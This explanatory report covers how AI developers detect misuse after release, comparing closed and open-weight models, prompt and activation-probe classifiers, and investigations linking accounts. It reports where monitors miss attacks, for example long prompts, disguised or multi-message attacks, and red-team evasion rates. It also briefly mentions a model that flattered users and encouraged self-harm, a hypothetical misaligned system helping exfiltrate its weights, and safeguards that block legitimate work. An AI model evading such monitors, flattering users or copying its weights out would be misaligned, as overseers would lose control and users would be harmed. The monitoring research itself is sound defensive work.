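# How AI developers can detect misuse of a model after release

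## What a developer can see once a model is released

Companies that build large AI models release them in two broad ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and let people use it through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its answers, so that anyone can download and run it. Either way, some people will use the model to cheat, harass or attack others, and no test before release can show who they will be. The developer learns of this misuse, if at all, through signals, which are observations after release that can indicate someone is misusing the model. A signal might be an automated alert on a suspicious prompt, a match with a known abuse image or an email from a victim.

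### Misuse and other ways a model can do harm

Misuse means using a model to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that the user does so intentionally and against the developer's wishes. Its example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure. The paper distinguishes misuse from three other kinds of risk. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In mistakes, the harm comes from ignorance, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise between many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

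In this view, misuse differs from misalignment in which party has the bad intent, and real cases can mix the two. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company. The account holder may also be innocent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports attempted misuse by attackers who had stolen its business customers' login credentials.

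A developer can see only text, images and account activity, and must infer intent from them. The same request to translate "your deposit has arrived, please send a screenshot" into Swahili could come from a landlord or a fraudster.

### Who holds the evidence

An operator can monitor an AI system's hardware, incoming prompts, internal computations and outputs, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. All four are found where the model runs, so what a developer can see depends heavily on whose machine that is.

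A closed model is one that users can reach only through the developer's own service or an authorised cloud provider. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers receive the prompt and send back the answer, so OpenAI can record both with the account. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and their scores from automated screens. The developer also knows who holds the account and can close it.

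Contracts can limit what a developer sees. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible business customers can choose to have OpenAI keep no prompts or responses after it processes a request. Automated checks still run on each request. A newer system, Private Safety Processing, also compares related requests, using content that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The one exception is that if a screen detects possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM), photographed or generated, in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the contract.

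In June 2026, Anthropic adopted a stricter policy for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers them, on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. But Anthropic does not always receive the retained records. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models from several developers. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores these records itself, may have its own reviewers read flagged traffic, and does not share the records with the model's developer. Some eligible customers are exempt from the retention requirement until the end of December 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement Anthropic has designed for them, in which the logs can stay in the customer's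 own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems scan them, and the alerts go to the customer's staff.

The developer of a closed model controls its weights but may not be able to read the traffic. If a business builds a product on the API, the developer may know only the business, not the people using its product. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of content logging responsible for keeping their own users within its policies.

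An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can also pay an inference host, a company that runs such models on its own servers. The host receives the prompts, returns the outputs, knows its customers and can cut them off. The developer can do this only if it also acts as a host, and only for its own customers. Hosts differ in how much they keep. AWS retains flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule, although its screening for apparent child sexual abuse material covers Bedrock generally.

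If a user runs the weights on their own machine, the prompts, the outputs and the user's identity stay with the user, and nobody else can cut off access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its model can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. If the user runs the weights on a rented cloud server, the cloud company knows who pays for the server and can switch it off, but it does not operate the model and would not ordinarily see the prompts.

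Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A lone fraudster who wants to use one will probably need a hosting provider, although writing a scam message does not require a model that large.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

A model's weights are stored in a file, and a copy works without contacting the developer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that once weights are public, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Model hubs, the sites that distribute model files, can delete a model, which is a real barrier to many casual users but does not stop a determined person from finding a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected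 version.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

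Central monitoring fails for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that people can use and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight or control. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is separate software that users can leave out. Users can also modify the model itself, and the resulting derivative may behave quite differently from the model the developer tested. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Tse and colleagues add that the developer cannot trace a particular instance of misuse to its source.

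Developers can't see how people use open-weight models they run themselves, and this privacy is one of the main attractions of open weights. Bengio and colleagues count it as a benefit that users can keep sensitive data on their own devices rather than send it to a third party. A version that reported every prompt to its developer would remove that benefit, and a user who controls the software could switch the reporting off anyway.

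A developer can at least postpone the loss by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API before finally publishing the full weights. Until then, Z.AI controlled the channels through which people used the model. Publishing the weights ended that control permanently, because a company cannot close a model again after opening it.

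### One scam, followed from prompt to complaint

Suppose a fraudster wants to sell fake investments to people whose language the fraudster does not speak. A model writes the opening message, the fraudster sends it to strangers through a messaging app, and the model translates the replies. One recipient pays, realises it was a scam and complains.

| Point in the scam | Who could notice | Is it the developer? |
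|---|---|---|
| The model writes the opening message | Whoever runs the model or holds its logs | Often, with a closed model. With an inference host, it is the host. On the fraudster's own machine, nobody else can notice. |
| The message goes out to strangers | The operator of the messaging app | No |
| A recipient grows suspicious | The recipient, and the app's operator if the recipient reports the message | Only by luck |
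| The model translates the victim's replies | Whoever runs the model or holds its logs | The same as for the opening message |
| The victim sends money | The victim's bank, or a cryptocurrency exchange | No |
| The victim complains | The app's operator, the bank, the police or a regulator | Only if the victim writes to it or someone passes the complaint on |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Although the requests passed through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. It then banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. Based on the scammers' conversations, OpenAI thinks they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it does not know how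 much money they took.

The other case is the one in the table that involved luck. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes fake job offers that promised high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. The scammers texted one of these offers, written by ChatGPT, to an apparently random set of British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. People who replied were sent to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram, where the introductory messages did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could see only part of the scam. But because the scammers relied on ChatGPT for translation, OpenAI also saw conversations in which victims demanded refunds, even though nobody had reported these complaints to the company.

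If either network had used a downloaded model, WhatsApp could still have found the same suspicious accounts, and the same investigator could still have received a text from a stranger. But OpenAI would have had no accounts to search or ban.

### The signals, and how to measure them

Some signs of misuse appear within the developer's own service. An automated screen called a classifier can score a prompt, an output or a conversation for a given kind of misuse. Investigators can then look for links between suspicious accounts to see whether one operation runs them, and developers publish some of the findings as threat reports. For images, a service can compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images.

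Other signals appear only after the output leaves the developer's systems. A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated content that a matching detector can find. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Platforms where people post, send or sell content can tell the developer what they have taken down, and victims, researchers and regulators can report incidents to it. For a downloaded model, the developer has to rely on indirect traces, such as derivatives that appear on public hubs.

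Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of misuse it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse.

In an invented test set of 100 scam conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, a classifier flags 80 of the scams, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 10 of the harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1%. Of its 90 flags, 80 are correct, so its precision is about 89%. People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is about 11% here and would be higher if scams were rarer in the traffic.

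All three figures are easy to calculate on a test set, where someone has already labelled every conversation, but live traffic has no such labels. A developer that can review flagged cases can estimate precision from them, but estimating recall also requires estimating how much misuse went unflagged.

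## Classifiers that screen prompts and outputs

A developer with millions of users cannot have its staff read every conversation, and having a second large model check them all is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a checker about as capable as the main model could double the cost. Developers therefore use a cheap classifier to score all the traffic and a more expensive one to check only what the first one flags.

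### The path of a single request

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a company's payroll server. In outline, this happens:

1. The prompt arrives, and the first screen gives it a score for a particular kind of misuse, here cyberattacks.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the model answers as usual. If it goes above, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, often a small language model that the developer has trained on its own policy.
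3. Screening can continue while the model writes, because some prompts look harmless until the answer takes shape.
4. Depending on the second score, the system lets the answer through, cuts it off, or logs the exchange, in some cases for a human reviewer.

Many false alarms from the first screen are acceptable because each one takes only a little extra computing. Users usually won't know that their harmless question went to the second classifier.

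Developers divide the work between the stages differently. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first stage in OpenAI's design only checks whether a conversation touches a sensitive topic such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then decides whether the conversation is dangerous. At Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues work, the first stage already checks for attempts to extract dangerous information.

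A screen can prevent harm only if it runs before the user receives the answer. A later screen can take longer and consider more text, and the developer can use its flags to decide which accounts to look at. Anthropic used both kinds in the cases it describes in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released in July, lists classifiers that can stop an answer midway, real-time scans of certain conversations, and automated checks for patterns across conversations.

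### Text classifiers, probes and conversation monitors

A text classifier is a model that takes in a prompt or an answer and returns a score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an early Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers* that used one classifier to score prompts and another to score answers as the model wrote them. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appeared, they could amend the constitution and generate new examples.

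The second classifier in this design scored the answer without the prompt, so it could miss answers in coded language, which can look harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. They paid testers to attack both versions. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The new design's rate was about half the old one's, but it is based on only two cases. The new design also took 50% more computing.

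Probes are much cheaper. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights, *b* a learned constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

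A single odd word can raise a probe's score, so the Anthropic team averages the score over 16 tokens during training. But averaging over a whole prompt can miss harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues inserted requests for help with cyberattacks into very long prompts of ordinary code, and a linear probe that averaged over the entire prompt missed 99% of them. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%.

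A conversation monitor scores everything said so far, or a whole session after it ends. This helps when a user begins with innocent questions and escalates, or when something earlier in the conversation innocently explains a worrying message. These monitors are expensive to run because a session with an AI agent can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### A cyber probe tested in November 2026

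*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues built for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score at each token also depends on earlier messages.

The team wanted the probe to locate harm within a conversation, which requires labels for parts of the conversation. A language model divided each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation, then applied a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy to each chunk. Where an answer was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. The training set had about 52,000 conversations and just over a million labelled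 chunks, drawn from real use, automated attacks and outside suppliers.

Training and testing used only labeled chunks, so the results leave out many of the most ambiguous cases, and they measure agreement with another model's labels rather than with human experts.

The team set the alarm threshold at two levels. The strict setting allowed the probe to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set, and the loose setting allowed 5%. On new data, the probe did as follows:

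| What the probe flagged | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmful chunks | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless conversations in the same test set | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Harmless coding sessions from another dataset | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Harmful single requests from a public benchmark | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| Harmless security requests from the same benchmark | 2.0% | 5.7% |

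The study mainly compares the probe with Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the team prompted to classify text. At the loose setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. For whole conversations, the rates were much closer, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's advantage in finding the harmful part matters if the system has to cut off an answer, but a developer that only wants a list of suspicious conversations gains much less at this setting. At the strict setting, the probe still caught more of the harmful conversations, 80.2% against 64.9%.

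The probe also flagged more of the chunks labeled harmless than Kimi K3 did, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. Many of these false alarms came from otherwise harmful conversations. Alfano and colleagues read some of these chunks and many appeared harmful, so some of the labels may be wrong.

At the strict setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the automated attacks but only 72.7% of those from real use. A developer that tests its screen only on attacks it generated itself could therefore considerably overestimate the screen's recall.

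At the loose setting, alerts also came late or not at all in about a third of the test set's 2,828 harmful conversations. The first alert came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of them, and no alert came in another 168.

In a separate test, the team replayed attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The share of attempts that succeeded was 8.27% without the probe, while 0.56% succeeded without setting off an alarm when the probe was used at the loose setting. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it. Even without that feedback, at least one attack succeeded without being flagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

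The probe slows the system slightly. The team ran Beam on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users and held back each piece of text until the probe had scored it. Output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate, fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report

Anthropic has published figures from live traffic. Its system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a linear probe as the first screen. If the probe's score is high enough, a small language model scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

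final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, scoring real requests without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The full system would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it used 3.5% as much computing as the older pair of classifiers. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness. No tester found a method that made the model answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

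The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 system, but it also gives a rate of 0.073% for its own version of that older design. Most of the improvement therefore does not come from the new architecture. The 0.05% includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate, and it does not measure how much misuse went unnoticed.

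Google DeepMind's paper informed the probes that now run in Gemini, but its error rates come from test sets. These error rates cover cyber misuse and, unlike Anthropic's, apply only to prompts. The table compares the team's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model instructed to act as a classifier.

| Type of traffic | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
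| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These numbers depend partly on how Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A developer more worried about attacks could give missed attacks more weight, which would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms on programmers' ordinary requests.

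The weighted error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of uncertainty overlap with those for either one alone. A combination like this can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because the figure covers potentially harmful activity, a stricter threshold would raise it even if actual misuse stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can interfere with harmless use and lets affected users retry a prompt on a less capable model.

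The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals, so they don't show what share of misuse a screening classifier would catch. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI also makes the model refuse more and gives its monitors more context. The company warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious link to security.

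### Why most flags can be wrong

None of these developers' figures measures the precision of flags on live traffic, meaning the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how rare the misuse is.

Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations involve misuse. A first screen with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 90 out of roughly 10,090, or 0.9%.

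A second screen, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, then checks those flags. It keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 45%, and a few reviewers could read all 181 conversations in a day or two. However, the two screens together miss 19 of the original 100 cases, whereas the first screen alone missed 10.

This calculation assumes that the two screens' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Many of the harmless conversations that the first screen wrongly flags will be the kind that any screen would wrongly flag, such as a student's question about a famous hack. In Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions. If the second screen wrongly flagged 14% of the 10,000 harmless conversations that the first screen flagged, about 1,400 would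 remain and precision would be about 5%.

Using two different kinds of classifier may help detect misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and that combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks. They measured this on attempted attacks, so their results are better evidence about missed misuse than about false alarms.

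Some kinds of misuse are also much more common than one in 100,000. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it produce new replies in past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. If misuse were that common, the first screen in the example would have a precision of about 7%. For much rarer misuse, such as serious attempts to make a biological weapon, precision would be far lower. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. If 100 of the 10 million requests were misuse and the system refused them all, the other 4,900 refusals, or 98%, would be mistakes.

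Whether wrongly flagging a user is acceptable depends on what the developer does in response. A researcher who is refused one answer can rephrase the question or ask a weaker model, but wrongly closing a company's account could stop its business.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) argues that someone trying to make a known pathogen would probably need tailored help many times, so a single answer that gets past a classifier matters less. If the classifier had an independent 50% chance of catching each request, the chance of five in a row getting through would be about 3%. But someone who finds a wording that works will use it again, and screening the later requests then adds little protection.

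### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

Classifiers work best when the harm is visible in the exchange. They can recognize a request for instructions to make a nerve agent without any context, but other requests require a little. In one of Alfano and colleagues' synthetic test conversations, a user described a job as routine "offboarding" and then told an AI agent to overwrite a billing database with random data so that nobody could recover it. The probe flagged both the instruction and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

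Much misuse involves no single prompt or output that looks harmful. Anthropic describes a group that posed as hiring managers to defraud job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. The group asked Claude to make its clumsy English sound like a native speaker's and to write interview questions. Millions of honest people make the same requests, so a classifier that flagged all of these requests would be useless.

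Requests for code cause the same difficulty. Another user wanted to break into security cameras with leaked passwords, but much of what they asked Claude for was routine: rewriting a data-collection tool to make it easier to maintain, collecting web addresses, and improving a search page. Anthropic notes that some of these techniques have legitimate uses and that the purpose became clear only from the user's wider activity. In a third case, a commercial influence operation had Claude decide whether each of its more than 100 fake social media accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore particular posts, and a single decision to like a moderate political post reveals almost nothing about such an operation.

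A better classifier won't solve this, because the evidence it needs is outside the exchange it screens. OpenAI similarly says that a user can assemble a cyberattack from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products. To find these attacks, investigators have to link activity across accounts.

### Customers who forbid storage, and models sold through clouds

A screen needs the text only while the model is processing it, so it can run even for customers whose data the developer may not keep, as OpenAI's checks do under its zero-retention terms. For these customers, however, the developer cannot rescan old conversations with a better classifier, and its reviewers cannot read a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right. If reviewers see only an alert's category and severity, as in OpenAI's newer system, they could not tell which of the 181 alerts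 in the example above were the 81 real cases and which were the 100 false alarms.

The gap also affects how well a developer can measure and improve its screens. To forecast harassment and other violations, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It may therefore know least about the business customers who opt out of storage, and their traffic may differ considerably from ordinary chats. This matters for training because adding examples from real use and from outside suppliers helped Reflection AI's probe catch misuse that differed from the synthetic attacks.

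When a cloud company sells access to a model, the classifier has to run on the cloud company's servers, and the alerts may stay there. Because AWS does not share its Bedrock records with developers, a classifier there can catch misuse of Claude without Anthropic finding out. When logs are kept in a customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's arrangement sends the alerts to the customer's staff. This should work well against a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password, but it is much less useful if the customer itself is misusing the model.

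### Screens for open-weight models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government bodies. Moonshot could decide how to screen the model's prompts and outputs until the weights were published, after which each inference host could decide for itself.

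Hosts can use a text classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard with any model, because it needs only the prompt and the answer. Probes are harder to add because they need the model's activations, which ordinary serving software does not expose. Alfano and colleagues have published instructions for connecting their probe to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. They say that Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a similar set-up for Kimi K3 in October 2026 but did not release it openly.

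*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free software library that lets a host attach its own probes to a model running on vLLM. The host can make a probe block the next token until the probe has produced a score, or run the probe in the background, which adds no delay but may flag misuse only after the user has read the answer. The host also chooses whether the system stops a request or lets it continue unchecked when a blocking probe takes too long.

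A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. Reflection AI's probe works on Beam and applies one fixed cyber policy, so a host offering twenty models would need twenty probes just to screen for cyber misuse. Fine-tuning can change a model's activations, so the host would also have to test whether a model's probe still works on its fine-tuned derivatives.

A company hosting an open-weight model can run it without classifiers. Screening costs money and sometimes annoys paying customers, and a customer blocked by one host can try another. A user with enough hardware can run the model at home without screening. When a host's classifier flags a customer, the model's developer learns of it only if the host passes the alert on.

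## Investigating accounts and linking them into operations

When a classifier flags an exchange, the developer knows only that this one exchange looked harmful. Someone has to investigate to learn who sent it, what other accounts that person has, and what they are trying to do.

### From a flag to an operation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. The company uses what they learn to improve its classifiers and shares some findings with governments and other companies.

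An investigation can begin with a small lead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One investigation began with a single blocked request for help with a grant application, and another with a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service.

An operation can produce thousands of conversations, too many for a person to read. For the cases in its March 2025 report, Anthropic condensed them in two ways. In Clio, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation, software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title. An analyst can then look through the groups for anything odd before opening individual conversations. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so an analyst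 can see a pattern spread over many small steps in one paragraph.

Suppose fifty accounts ask a model to write polite messages to job applicants. Clustering would group them with thousands of honest recruiters, because it sorts conversations by content, not by author. An investigator would still have to notice that the fifty accounts all name the same non-existent employer. Anthropic credits the two methods, along with its classifiers, for the cases in that report, but does not say which found which case.

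Investigators link accounts by looking for traces the accounts share. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains several examples of such traces, but each kind can be misleading.

| What the accounts share | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A network address | Two Chinese surveillance cases used the same exit address of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's own address | Strangers use the same VPN |
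| Sign-up and payment habits | Thousands of accounts combined disposable email addresses with virtual payment cards | Some honest customers also value privacy |
| A script or template | An operator in Bangladesh used 29 accounts and one program, which always requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts | People copy and sell templates |
| What users reveal about themselves | Iranian propaganda workers hid their location but repeatedly named their employers in conversation | Users can lie |

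Some operations leave almost no technical links between their accounts. Anthropic connected several accounts to an exiled Iranian opposition group even though the users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. The users did share an AI agent platform and a set of working instructions, and at least four of them worked for the group's official media outlets.

Linking accounts can also include innocent activity. In a case about software for military drones, Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a small team of Russian freelancers. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic defines disrupting such a weapons case as banning every account it can link to the actor, so it presumably banned all nine. The false alarms discussed in the previous section are a problem here too. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated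 with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Finally, investigators may be able to match an operation with a group that security researchers already know, by comparing targets, tools and habits. These matches are often uncertain to some degree. For example, Anthropic has only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran an operation to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria, and medium confidence that a contractor ran a separate system for monitoring dissidents.

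### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases give little idea of what attackers usually do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned for such activity in that period, chosen because the team knew enough about what they had done to classify it under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

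The team summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods mentioned in the summary, and matched them with the catalogue. This produced 13,873 recorded actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories. The accounts most often used AI for preparation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter report on the study, says that 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in.

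Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed, and what harm resulted or could have resulted. The team added these instead of multiplying them so that an account used to build working malware would still score high even with no known victim. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second.

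That rise might reflect more dangerous attackers, better detection, or both. Better detection alone could have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half-year, and the developer at first catches a fifth of each group. It bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If the developer then starts catching half of the higher-risk attackers, it bans 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the attackers have not changed.

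Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point out that the methods changed in the same direction, with searches for user accounts inside a compromised system rising by 8.9% and phishing falling by 8.6%. This is some evidence of real change, but the figures come from the same sample, so a new detector for activity inside networks could have produced them too.

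A sample of caught accounts cannot show what share of attackers Anthropic catches, or how the attackers it misses behave. Guru and colleagues write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but the study reports shares of a selected sample, which could rise even if the number of actors fell. Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably also favours busy or careless attackers over cautious ones. The study treats each account as an actor, but one person can have many accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did.

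The data also doesn't include legitimate users for comparison. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but without knowing what share of legitimate users do, nobody can tell whether using it makes an account more suspicious.

The study is more useful for deciding what investigators should look for. A typical account used 16 techniques. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used even more techniques. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals for this kind of automation, since counting suspicious techniques would not have singled out the campaign.

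### Four cases from September 2026

Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. Four of them show how much the company discloses about how it detects misuse. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups that misuse AI.

| Case | How long it ran | What exposed it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not stated | Not stated | Disrupted the activity and strengthened its safeguards |
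| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | A month, in spring 2026 | Not stated | Disrupted the activity and strengthened its safeguards |
| A platform for virus researchers | Start not stated; back within days of the May 2026 bans | A classifier blocked a grant application | Banned the accounts, helped take down relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies |
| Alibaba's distillation campaign | Anthropic counted traffic from May to July 2026 | No specific trigger given | Banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, after which the traffic moved to another |

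Anthropic says its attribution of **GTG-20006** is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude at every stage of its work. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, so it had already done serious harm by the time it was exposed.

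The report gives one operator's alias and the names of some of the group's malware, details that other defenders can use. It does not give the number of accounts, the date of the first misuse or the date of the ban. Without those dates, nobody outside the company can work out how long the group had access, which would be better evidence of how well detection worked than the list of victims is.

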